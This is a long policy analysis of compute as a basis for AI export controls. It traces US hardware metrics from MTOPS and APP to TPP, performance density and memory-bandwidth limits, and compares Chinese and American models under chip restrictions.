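Better methods have the same effect on language models. Researchers usually measure this algorithmic progress by how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance falls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate that it falls by a factor of two to six each year, and says that the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, draws on published estimates to give a range of 3 to 60 for the yearly factor.

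These rates have very different consequences. Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. After three years of threefold progress a year, the same capability would take 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which 1,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak could do in about three and a half months. With sixtyfold progress a year, a single H100 could do the training in two weeks. *The Closing Window* warns that controls on compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

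Ho and colleagues looked directly at models with similar training compute, but this didn't narrow the range much. Capability rose by between 0.1 and 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. In ECI points, the range is about 2 to 38 a year, with a median of roughly 10.

The rate may also depend on how much compute a developer has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more at larger scales: the switch to the transformer (the network design behind current language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. This conclusion relies on extrapolation from smaller experiments. If it is right, a developer limited to small training runs gains less from the same published ideas than one with a large cluster, and the single-GPU scenario is further away than the average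 rate implies.

Algorithmic progress weakens a fixed limit on compute more than it weakens a relative advantage in compute. A country with a constant amount of compute can train better models every year. But a rival with ten times as much can use the same methods and stay ahead, as long as the extra compute still helps.

### Compute at the time of use, and data

A user can also get better results from a trained model by using more compute on each answer. A model that solves a programming problem on 10% of its attempts has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts, though this helps only if someone can tell which attempt is right. Krajewski and colleagues found that the results of repeated attempts at programming tasks followed a regular curve. Extra attempts also lowered the failure measure in their formula faster for models with more training compute, so the two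 uses of compute reinforce each other.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that extra compute at the time of use could make a model below a training compute threshold as powerful as models above it. But someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual compute might not be able to use most of it productively. Using extra compute this way weakens the link between training compute and capability, but not the link between chips and capability, because the extra compute also requires chips. It also makes a model's capability depend on each user's budget.

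Better data can also replace some compute. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, cites many studies in which removing duplicates or selecting better training text reduced the need for larger models. Heim and Koessler report that improvements made after the main training run can match the effect of 5 to 20 times more training compute, although in 2024 they usually required only about 1% as much compute as the main run. Developers now use much more compute at that stage, so a compute count that excludes it has become less informative.

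### Hooker's objection and the first-filter reply

Hooker argues that compute thresholds are likely to fail because the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Some of the evidence is that small models have beaten much larger ones. Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. Hooker also argues that nobody has justified the specific thresholds governments chose, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale.

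The comparisons between models are weaker evidence against compute as a measure of capability than against model size. An 8-billion-parameter model uses as much training compute as a 180-billion-parameter one if its developer trains it on 22.5 times as much text. The newer models also benefited from better methods. Hooker's point about prediction is stronger, because even Krajewski and colleagues' successful forecasts depended on knowing the training recipe.

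Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, but reply to Hooker that it should serve only as a first filter. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold would have to notify the government and test the model, and the results would determine the necessary safeguards. Measuring capability directly would be more accurate, but it requires a finished or nearly finished model, whereas officials can use compute as a warning before then.

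This is a good defence of reporting rules. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer loses some time and money on tests. Hooker's objection still applies to dangerous models below the threshold, which the filter would miss. The defence is also weaker for export controls, because no later test could correct a decision to refuse a shipment of chips. Hooker would instead adjust the threshold each year to the models released that year and combine compute with other measures in a risk index.

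### Chinese models under hardware limits

Chinese developers provide the closest thing to a practical test, because US rules have limited their access to advanced chips since 2022. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed American ones on the ECI by an average of seven months from 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In April 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on several benchmarks and put it about eight months behind (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*). In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could be up to nine months.

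Gaps sound much smaller when they are given as percentages. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, gave about 3% in October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). A percentage means little on a scale whose zero is set by convention. On the ECI, a model at 146 is 2.7% below one at 150, but at the recent rate of 14 points a year, that 4-point gap is more than three months of progress.

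The most recent single-scale figure is much less favourable to China. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported on 8 December that no Chinese model was in the top ten of the Artificial Analysis index, another combined score. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, which was 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. The gap was 4 points in January. Some of the increase comes from a change to the index, which now gives more weight to unpublished questions and complex agent tasks, on which Chinese models do worse. The rest is harder to dismiss, because Huxiu also reports that the gap grew from 12 to 18 points in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by 7 and the best Chinese score by 1.

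Results on particular tasks vary more. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Developers choose which results to publish, but K3 also ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index at the time. In the same month, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen (2026) in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Judging K3 by its rank on the general index would have badly overestimated its ability to carry out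 cyberattacks.

That difference did not last long. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), also from 8 December, found that Moonshot's October model matched Anthropic's June model on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. Neither model completed the hardest range. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the leading models, and it thinks that this lag has broadly held. When the leading models are improving quickly, a model that is only a few months behind can score 44 percentage points lower.

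### How much distillation explains

Developers can get a capable model from limited compute through distillation, which means training it on the answers of a stronger model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes how common this has become. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and built 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to improve Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

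Distillation lets a developer build a more capable model than its own compute would otherwise allow, because the developer benefits from compute that another company paid for. But Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. A company that relied on it entirely would also have to wait for its rivals to release better models before it could improve its own.

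Sources disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and none estimated its share. The documents show that Chinese researchers and companies use distillation widely, but not how good their models would be without it.

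### Two readings of the gap

Critics of the controls can point out that, after four years of restrictions, Chinese models are usually less than a year behind. If the aim was to keep a dangerous ability out of reach, delaying it by several months is a poor result, especially when the model that catches up is free to download.

Defenders reply that the gap would have been smaller without the controls. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI has more than 36 times as much computing power as DeepSeek. By the relation between compute and capability that Ho and colleagues found in Meta's models, a 36-fold difference corresponds to about 0.6 capability units, or roughly a year of progress at the leading companies' pace. This calculation is very rough because it assumes that both companies use the same share of their chips for training and have equally good methods. But a year is a little longer than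 the gaps of seven to nine months on general tests, as one would expect if hardware held Chinese developers back and distillation or good engineering made up part of the difference.

This is stronger evidence that compute matters than that export controls worked. OpenAI also has far more money than DeepSeek and would probably have bought more chips even without the controls. Measuring the controls' effect would require knowing how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without them, and nobody has observed that. The widening gap in late 2026 doesn't settle the matter either, because American companies were also using AI much more in their own research.

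A gap in months also does not measure how much work each country's AI systems can do. A company with 36 times the computing power can run many more copies of a model, serve more customers and try more research ideas, even if its best model is only slightly better. If the controls are meant to limit the total amount of AI work done in China, they could be succeeding even while Chinese models stay close behind on every benchmark.

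## How export rules have measured computing hardware

Export officials can't test a model that a foreign buyer has yet to train, so they limit the hardware and assume that the model's capability will depend on it. US officials have written such rules since the 1980s, when they mainly wanted to keep computers out of nuclear weapons design and code-breaking. They have changed the measure several times, usually because ordinary computers had reached the limit or because manufacturers had designed products to fit just under it.

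### One number for supercomputers

In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to coordinate their exports of supercomputers. According to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the US government, they used a list of the ten or so fastest machines for the first seven years. New computers came under the controls if they could do more than 100 million floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts) per second. The two governments didn't publish the terms, and manufacturers came to see their decisions as arbitrary.

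In 1990 the US and its allies replaced the list with a published formula, Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), which gives a computer's peak speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). It includes whole-number arithmetic and adjusts for the bit length of the numbers, so officials could rate personal computers and supercomputers on the same scale. In 1991 the US and Japan agreed to treat any computer of 195 MTOPS or more as a supercomputer.

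Within two years, that limit covered office workstations. When Bill Clinton visited the computer maker Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee asked him to raise it because the company's workstations exceeded it. The limit rose to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994. By 2002, exporters needed licences for sales to countries of concern only above 190,000 MTOPS, according to the US Congress's auditing office (GAO, 2006). The 1991 and 2002 limits belonged to different rules, but the nearly thousandfold increase shows how quickly a fixed speed stops identifying exceptional computers.

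### Which weapons needed which computers

Goodman and colleagues tried to base the limit on evidence. They argued that controls make sense only if important military work requires powerful computers, countries of concern have the skill to do that work, and governments can keep such computers from spreading.

From these conditions they derived a range for the limit. The bottom was the level below which computers were too common, too small or too easy to upgrade to control, which they put at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. The top was the level at which the next important military applications began. They found a group of research applications starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and a group of military operations, including detailed weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles, at about 10,000. A limit of 6,000 would therefore have been enforceable and useful.

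But Goodman and colleagues expected the uncontrollable level to reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. By then, computers whose export could not be controlled would be able to run both groups of applications. They recommended reviewing the limit at least once a year.

They also questioned the policy's assumptions that computing speed mattered most and that one number could represent it. Military command systems depend heavily on communication between computers, which CTP doesn't measure. For this reason, many important applications were essentially outside the controls, and a better-chosen MTOPS threshold would not have covered them.

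The government relied on the study when it revised the limits in January 1996. Exporters to Russia and China needed a licence to sell computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers and above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian ones. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), officials couldn't explain how they had chosen 2,000, which was well below the level the study had called uncontrollable. GAO also criticised the study for offering no empirical evidence that the computers were uncontrollable and for not assessing what other countries could do with them.

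The US Department of Energy studied that last question for nuclear weapons in 1998 and found that a computer's value depended on the complexity of the weapon and, even more, on having good data from nuclear tests. A country building its first simple weapons could manage with personal computers. India and Pakistan might make better use of computers between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS than before because they had just tested nuclear devices. The same hardware had become more useful to them without getting faster, much as a developer with better data can now train a better model with the same amount of compute.

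*High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, a follow-up to the Stanford study, concluded in 1998 that controls were still viable but much weaker. It had become hard to find applications that were extremely important, likely to interest a country of concern and impossible without a computer whose export could be controlled. By about 1999, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the national security agencies had found military applications across a range of MTOPS levels, but no definitive line between them. Companies were also about to sell single chips rated above 2,000 MTOPS.

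### Adjusted Peak Performance

By the 2000s, CTP also ranked computers in the wrong order. Cheap processors had become fast at the short-number arithmetic they used for sound and video, which raised their CTP scores. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) estimates that CTP overstated these processors' capability for scientific work by as much as a factor of two. Vector supercomputers, which apply each instruction to a whole row of numbers, looked too weak by comparison.

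In April 2006 the US therefore switched to Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which 40 countries had agreed on the previous December. The formula is

APP = *W*₁ × *R*₁ + *W*₂ × *R*₂ + … + *W*ₙ × *R*ₙ.

Each *R* is one processor's peak speed, in trillions of arithmetic operations per second on numbers of 64 bits or more. The weight *W* is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The weights are rough estimates of the share of peak speed that each kind of computer achieved on real applications, so APP partly corrects for the difference between peak and actual performance.

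Officials had also considered formulas that included memory or interconnect bandwidth, but rejected them because the terms were hard to define or the calculation needed manufacturers' confidential data. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) explains that a rating for export control has to be a single number that is easy to calculate, independent of software and open to government audit. An exporter could usually calculate APP from a sales brochure.

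APP counted only one server in a cluster connected by ordinary Ethernet, however many servers the cluster had. The AMD processors in the guide's examples were each worth 0.00156 after weighting. In Cray's XT3 supercomputer, which connected its processors with a specially designed network, every processor counted, so 4,096 of them had a total of 6.39. The same 4,096 processors in a cluster of four-processor servers on ordinary Ethernet had a total of 0.00624, because only four of them counted.

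The XT3's APP was therefore more than eight times the new limit of 0.75, while the cluster's was less than 1% of it. A special network makes a supercomputer better at many tasks, but not a thousand times better. The difference in APP reflects what governments could control, since anyone could buy ordinary servers and connect them. A low APP could therefore mean either that a computer was weak or that nobody could stop people from building it. BIS chose 0.75 partly because Chinese groups had already built powerful clusters from ordinary servers.

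APP also excluded arithmetic on numbers shorter than 64 bits, so a processor that couldn't handle 64-bit numbers scored zero. That rule made sense for simulating weapons, but AI developers came to rely on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so officials needed another measure for AI chips.

### October 2022: speed and links

In October 2022, BIS introduced a measure for AI chips that it later named total processing performance (TPP):

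TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers.

The H100 can do about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations or 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and both give a TPP of 15,832. Multiplying by the bit length therefore stops a manufacturer from getting a lower TPP by quoting a different number format, and if the results differ, the highest one counts.

Chips needed a licence for China if they had a TPP of 4,800 or more and could exchange 600 gigabytes per second or more with other chips. These limits closely matched NVIDIA's A100, which had a TPP of 4,992 and links of 600 gigabytes per second. A separate entry in the same package of rules had a 150-gigabyte limit and milder restrictions.

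A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so a manufacturer could avoid the requirement by staying below either one. NVIDIA did this by lowering the speed of the links.

| Chip | TPP | Links between chips, GB/s | Licence needed for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No |

The H800's TPP was more than three times the limit, but the chip was still legal to sell without a licence. The condition on link speed was reasonable in principle, since large models need many chips, but DeepSeek reportedly trained on H800s, which suggests that 400 gigabytes per second was fast enough. A rule that requires two high values is also easy to avoid, because the manufacturer can lower whichever specification matters least to its customers.

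The same rules restricted exports for use in Chinese supercomputers. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that could do 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second, within 41,600 cubic feet. That definition may explain why NVIDIA also cut the H800's 64-bit performance.

### October 2023: performance density

A year later, BIS closed this gap by dropping the condition on links. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough on its own to trigger the licence requirement, so the A800 and H800 both needed licences. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes the new rules as keeping the licence requirements for China while closing loopholes.

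A limit on TPP alone would have created another loophole, because a manufacturer could sell several small chips in place of one large one. Cutting the H100's design into quarters, for example, would give chips with a TPP of about 3,960, all below 4,800. A buyer could then get the same total compute from four times as many chips. BIS therefore added a second measure:

performance density = TPP / chip area in square millimetres.

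The area used to calculate performance density includes only processing dies with modern three-dimensional transistors. If an H100 were divided into four equal chips, each would have a quarter of the TPP and a quarter of the area, so its performance density would still be 19.4. Entry 3A090 of the US control list sets the limits. Part (a) covers the most powerful chips and part (b) those just below them. A chip falls under a part if it meets both conditions in any one row.

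| Part of entry 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | 4,800 or more | any |
| (a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| (b) | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
| (b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

Exporters of part (b) chips could notify BIS in advance and ship without a licence unless officials objected. Part (a) chips for data centres needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse for China. The A100 again seems to have been the reference point, since its performance density is about 6.0, just above the limit for part (a).

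NVIDIA designed the H20 to stay below these limits. Its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368, and its performance density is 2.9. Part (b) would have covered it if its TPP had reached 2,400 or its density had reached 3.2. The H20 was therefore outside the whole entry, although it has more memory bandwidth than the H100, which makes it well suited to generating text for small numbers of users.

Switching off some of the H20's circuits lowers its performance density as well as its TPP, because the unused circuits still count towards the chip's area. This doesn't create a loophole by itself, since the chip is slower at arithmetic. But neither measure takes account of memory.

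### Memory and transistor counts

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips next to the processor that provide most of an AI chip's memory bandwidth. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) introduced controls on advanced computing items, and ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* lists HBM as a new part (c) of entry 3A090. BIS measures HBM by dividing its bandwidth by the area of the stack, and the limit is 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre.

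This made it harder for Chinese companies to build their own AI chips with imported memory. But it applied to memory sold separately, not to memory already attached to a processor. BIS had recognised that memory bandwidth mattered but did not yet limit it in finished AI chips, so NVIDIA could still sell China the H20, which has 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth.

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also had to find a measure for foundries, which manufacture chips to other companies' designs. A foundry knows a die's size and manufacturing process but may not know how fast the finished chip will be, and a customer could lie about the chip's purpose. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks to help foundries and packaging companies comply. It required them to presume that an advanced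 chip fell under 3A090(a) unless they could show otherwise.

One way to show otherwise was to estimate the transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the transistor density of the manufacturing process. A trusted foundry or packaging company could clear a finished chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*.

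A transistor count is a poor measure of performance, as the H20 shows, but the rule uses it only to separate chips that are almost certainly too small to be powerful AI processors from chips that need a closer look. A foundry can also check the count without relying on what the customer says. The planned increases are sensible because ordinary chips will gain transistors, though nobody can be sure they will do so at that rate.

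### The H20 and its reversal

In April 2025, the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. NVIDIA disclosed that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The published limits on TPP and performance density still did not cover the H20, so the government had in effect added new criteria by writing to one company. This was quicker than rewriting the entry, but it gave other manufacturers no formula they could apply to their own chips.

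In July, NVIDIA announced that the government had assured the company it would grant the licences. The licence requirement stayed in place, but officials now intended to approve sales they had effectively stopped three months earlier. The chip's specifications had not changed. A measurement can determine which products officials review, but the outcome also depends on policy.

### January 2026: a limit on compute and memory

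The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set a published limit on the memory bandwidth of finished AI chips. Since 15 January 2026, officials have reviewed applications to export some chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

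Some summaries of the rule use "or" where the Federal Register has "and". A chip with a TPP of 20,000 and a memory bandwidth of 8,000 would qualify under "or" because of its TPP, but its memory bandwidth rules it out under "and".

The 2022 rule also used "and", but with the opposite effect. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so a manufacturer could avoid the rule by lowering one specification. Now a chip must stay below both limits to qualify for the easier review. In a performance space with compute on one axis and memory bandwidth on the other, the eligible chips are those inside a rectangle.

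The rule names two chips as examples, and the rectangle fits them closely.

| Chip | TPP (limit 21,000) | Memory bandwidth, GB/s (limit 6,500) |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,800 | about 6,000 |

AMD's MI325X is about 1% below the TPP limit and 8% below the memory limit, and the H200 is about a quarter below each. The government therefore seems to have set the limits to fit products it had already decided to consider. It is less likely to have estimated the point at which a chip becomes dangerous, since it would be a coincidence for that point to lie just above the MI325X.

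One advantage of writing the limits around existing chips is that a manufacturer can't design a new chip for China just inside the limits, as NVIDIA did with the H20 under the 2023 rules. According to BIS's summary of the rule, the new policy covers only chips that were already commercially available in the United States when it took effect. Applicants also have to explain any changes to a chip's specifications since its launch.

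The definition of memory bandwidth closes another possible loophole. It includes memory inside and outside the chip's package. Manufacturers must count any bandwidth to memory as memory bandwidth if they don't count it as interconnect bandwidth, so they can't leave it out of both figures. Applicants must also report interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power, but the rule sets no limits on them. The H200's links run at 900 gigabytes per second, which is above the limit BIS used in 2022.

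An independent US laboratory has to test a sample from each shipment and confirm the reported specifications. The 2006 system was designed to avoid the need for tests. Testing makes it harder to submit false figures, but it doesn't make TPP or memory bandwidth a better guide to what a buyer can do with the chips.

The rule also limits quantity. The total TPP of a product exported to China can't exceed half the total TPP of the same product shipped for use in the United States. Every H200 has the same TPP, so under this condition NVIDIA can export at most one to China for every two it ships for US use. The cap on the total computing power exported to China therefore rises as US sales grow.

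### November 2026: access to computing power

Chinese companies that couldn't import restricted chips could still rent them from data centres in third countries, because the export rules didn't cover providing computing power through the cloud. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an opinion to that effect in 2009 and repeated this position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the November rule is meant to close this route.

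The new licence requirement starts at 12,000,000 TPP of access, or about 758 H100s (12,000,000 / 15,832), for companies headquartered in China or the other places the rule covers. A data centre could provide 757 H100s and stay just below the limit, but 758 would exceed it by 656 TPP.

The number of H200s is also 758, because the H200 and H100 have the same TPP. But the H200s have 43% more total memory bandwidth, about 3,640 terabytes per second compared with 2,540 for the H100s. In January, BIS had used memory bandwidth to decide which chips were eligible for easier review, but in November it used only TPP to decide how much access needs a licence.

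TPP is also a rate, so the total depends on how many chips a company can use at once, not how long it uses them. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days and about 9.5 × 10²⁴ in a year. A company that rents the same chips for longer can train a larger model without crossing the limit.

The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres count as linked when they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Counting linked data centres together makes sense for training, because chips working on the same model have to exchange data constantly. It works less well for running finished models, since separate copies of a model can serve different users without communicating. A company might get a lot of computing power for running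 models from several unlinked data centres, each below the limit.

The licence requirement applies to new exports and also to data centres that start providing access above the limit after they receive the chips. Data centres that were already providing such access have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

The exemption for commercial recommender systems depends on what a company uses the chips for, which is closer to BIS's concern than a count of operations. But the exemption is harder to check, because officials need information about the programs customers run, while they can calculate TPP from a chip's specifications. A data centre that moved exempt chips to model training would presumably need a licence under the provisions on changes of use.

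The November rule also formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had published in January 2025 and never enforced. That rule would have set quotas in total TPP for many countries. It had also created an entry, 4E091, for the unpublished weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of AI models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. This was the closest US export controls had come to measuring a model itself, though training compute is only a proxy for what a model can do.

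The new limit on access covers clusters much too small to train a model at the old limit on weights in any practical time. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, or about five if they used 8-bit numbers throughout. The access limit is a cautious choice if better methods keep reducing the compute needed for dangerous abilities, but many data centres will need licences for access that could not produce a leading model. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster lists the 12,000,000 figure and the method of adding up linked data centres as key issues to raise.

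US rules now use "Super Intelligence", or SI, where they used to say "Artificial Intelligence". The Bureau of Industry and Security adopted the term because of an executive order, and it applies to the same technology. The rules still classify what they call advanced SI semiconductors by specifications such as TPP and performance density, not by any test of intelligence.

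## Choosing what an export threshold should measure

An official drafting an export rule has to decide what to measure before choosing a number, and the three views of capability have different implications for that decision. If models rank in much the same order across benchmarks, a government could set one threshold on a general index and expect most dangerous models to exceed it. If models' abilities are uneven, it would be better to set a separate threshold for each ability the government considers dangerous. People who think capability has no unit can accept either kind of threshold, but they would object to legal terms such as "twice as capable".

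Most export rules apply to chips, whose specifications do have units, so "10% more peak compute" has a clear meaning. But a chip with 10% more peak compute isn't necessarily 10% more dangerous. The drafter still has to pick the specifications that matter for the use the government fears.

### Five tests for a threshold

A good export threshold passes five tests:

- It tracks the worrying use, so products above the line are better at that use than products below it.
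- Exporters and officials can check it before the product ships.
- It is hard to design around. A manufacturer can get below the line only by giving up the performance the government wants to limit.
- It spares harmless goods.
- It ages slowly, or officials have a regular way to update it.

Improving a measure on one criterion often makes it worse on another. For example, a more detailed measure may track the worrying use better, but exporters will find it harder to calculate.

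*AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) explains that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires officials to consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and how well the control would limit its spread. Cremean concludes that controls on AI hardware have limited benefits and that officials should write them narrowly. The choice of measure affects the last two considerations. A limit that is easy to design around does little to stop a technology's spread, and a limit that covers harmless goods costs American companies sales without making anyone safer.

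### Two limits on two axes

Suppose a government wants to limit both peak compute, which matters most for training, and memory bandwidth, which matters most for generating text for a few users at a time. On a graph with compute on the horizontal axis and bandwidth on the vertical axis, the two limits are lines that divide the graph into four regions. A rule that restricts only chips above both limits covers the top right region, while a rule that restricts chips above either limit covers every region except the bottom left.

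The table applies both rules to three NVIDIA chips, with illustrative limits of 4,800 TPP and 3,000 gigabytes per second.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Restricted under "and" | Restricted under "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (40 GB) | 4,992 | about 1,500 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | No | Yes |

Under the "and" rule, NVIDIA could sell a version of the H100 with its full compute if it cut the memory bandwidth by just over 10%. Under the "or" rule, it would also have to cut the compute by about 70%. A third limit would widen this difference, because a chip could avoid the "and" rule by staying within any one of the three limits but would have to stay within all three to avoid the "or" rule.

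A product can also escape an "and" rule without any change to its design. Gupta and Reddie (2023), in *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls*, describe the WSE-2, a chip that the American company Cerebras makes from a whole silicon wafer. It has 123 times as many cores as an A100 and about a thousand times as much fast on-chip memory. Because so much of the work happens on one chip, links to other chips matter much less. The 2022 rule covered only chips with fast links, and according to Gupta and Reddie, Cerebras could export the WSE-2 without a licence.

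Even specialists mix up the two kinds of rule. Gupta and Reddie list the 2022 limits with "or", although an "or" rule would have covered the A800, which NVIDIA sold to China legally. The January 2026 rule makes licence reviews easier only for chips below both limits, as IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* says, but McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* joins the limits with "or".

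### General-purpose processors under the chip rules

An "or" rule leaves manufacturers fewer ways to avoid it, but it also covers products that nobody meant to control. Under the October 2023 chip rule, for example, a chip is covered if it meets any one of several combinations of TPP and performance density. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, checked more than 900 AI chip products against the rule, including some CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in almost every computer. BIS had not included CPUs in its list of the kinds of chip it wanted to cover. Yet CSET found that three Tachyum Prodigy CPUs and Tesla's D1 might need a full licence for China, and that 13 of Intel's Xeon data-centre CPUs seemed to fall under the lighter notification procedure.

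These CPUs had crossed the limits because their designers had added units for multiplying matrices. With these units, a company can run an AI model on the CPU without the delay of moving data to a separate chip. CSET expected more CPUs to cross the limits as designers kept adding such units.

The measure was also hard to apply to CPUs, whose makers rarely publish a peak speed for AI work. CSET calculated the peak by multiplying the operations per core per clock tick by the number of cores and the clock speed. Suppose a CPU has 60 cores that can each do 2,048 8-bit operations per tick. Its TPP is about 1,970 at a base speed of 2 billion ticks per second and about 2,950 at a boosted speed of 3 billion. Only the second figure is above 2,400, one of the rule's limits, and CSET pointed out that BIS had not said which speed to use.

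It is less clear that these CPUs were harmless. Alibaba Cloud was advertising Intel's Xeons as an alternative to specialised chips for running AI models. CSET warned that an exemption for CPUs would let Chinese companies run more models and free their specialised chips for training. But it warned too that the controls could push Chinese customers towards CPUs designed in China and cost American companies revenue. The same CPU can run a payroll program or a language model, so no limit on its specifications can separate harmless uses from worrying ones.

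Gaming chips raise the same problem, which the US rule addresses partly through a test of whether the manufacturer designed or marketed the chip for data centres. A company can change its marketing without changing the chip. *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025) suggests using features of the chip's design instead, so that an exempt gaming chip would be inherently poor at AI work. This is a better way to exempt harmless goods, because the limitation stays with the chip after the sale.

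### Composite numbers and representative workloads

A single composite number is the easiest limit to apply. An exporter can calculate TPP from a data sheet, and TPP separates strong training chips from weak ones fairly well. Its main weakness is that it leaves out memory, the only difference between the H100 and the H200. IFP notes that both contain the same logic die, but the H100 has five stacks of high-bandwidth memory and the H200 has six stacks of a more advanced kind.

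Officials could include memory in the composite, but the ranking of chips would then depend on how much weight they gave it, as with an index of benchmark scores. Suppose they multiplied TPP by memory bandwidth in terabytes per second. The H20 would score about 9,500 and the A100 about 7,500, even though the H20 has less than half the A100's TPP. The H20 is better for generating text for a few users, but the A100 is better for most training.

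Another option is to time chips on representative workloads, such as a training run and a text-generation task. Gupta and Reddie recommend setting limits for the workloads that worry the government. They point out that image-recognition networks do much more arithmetic per byte than language models, so a limit based on general specifications can miss a chip that excels at one of them. They suggest using results from MLPerf, a set of benchmarks on which companies time standard AI models, and making competitive entries a condition of an export licence.

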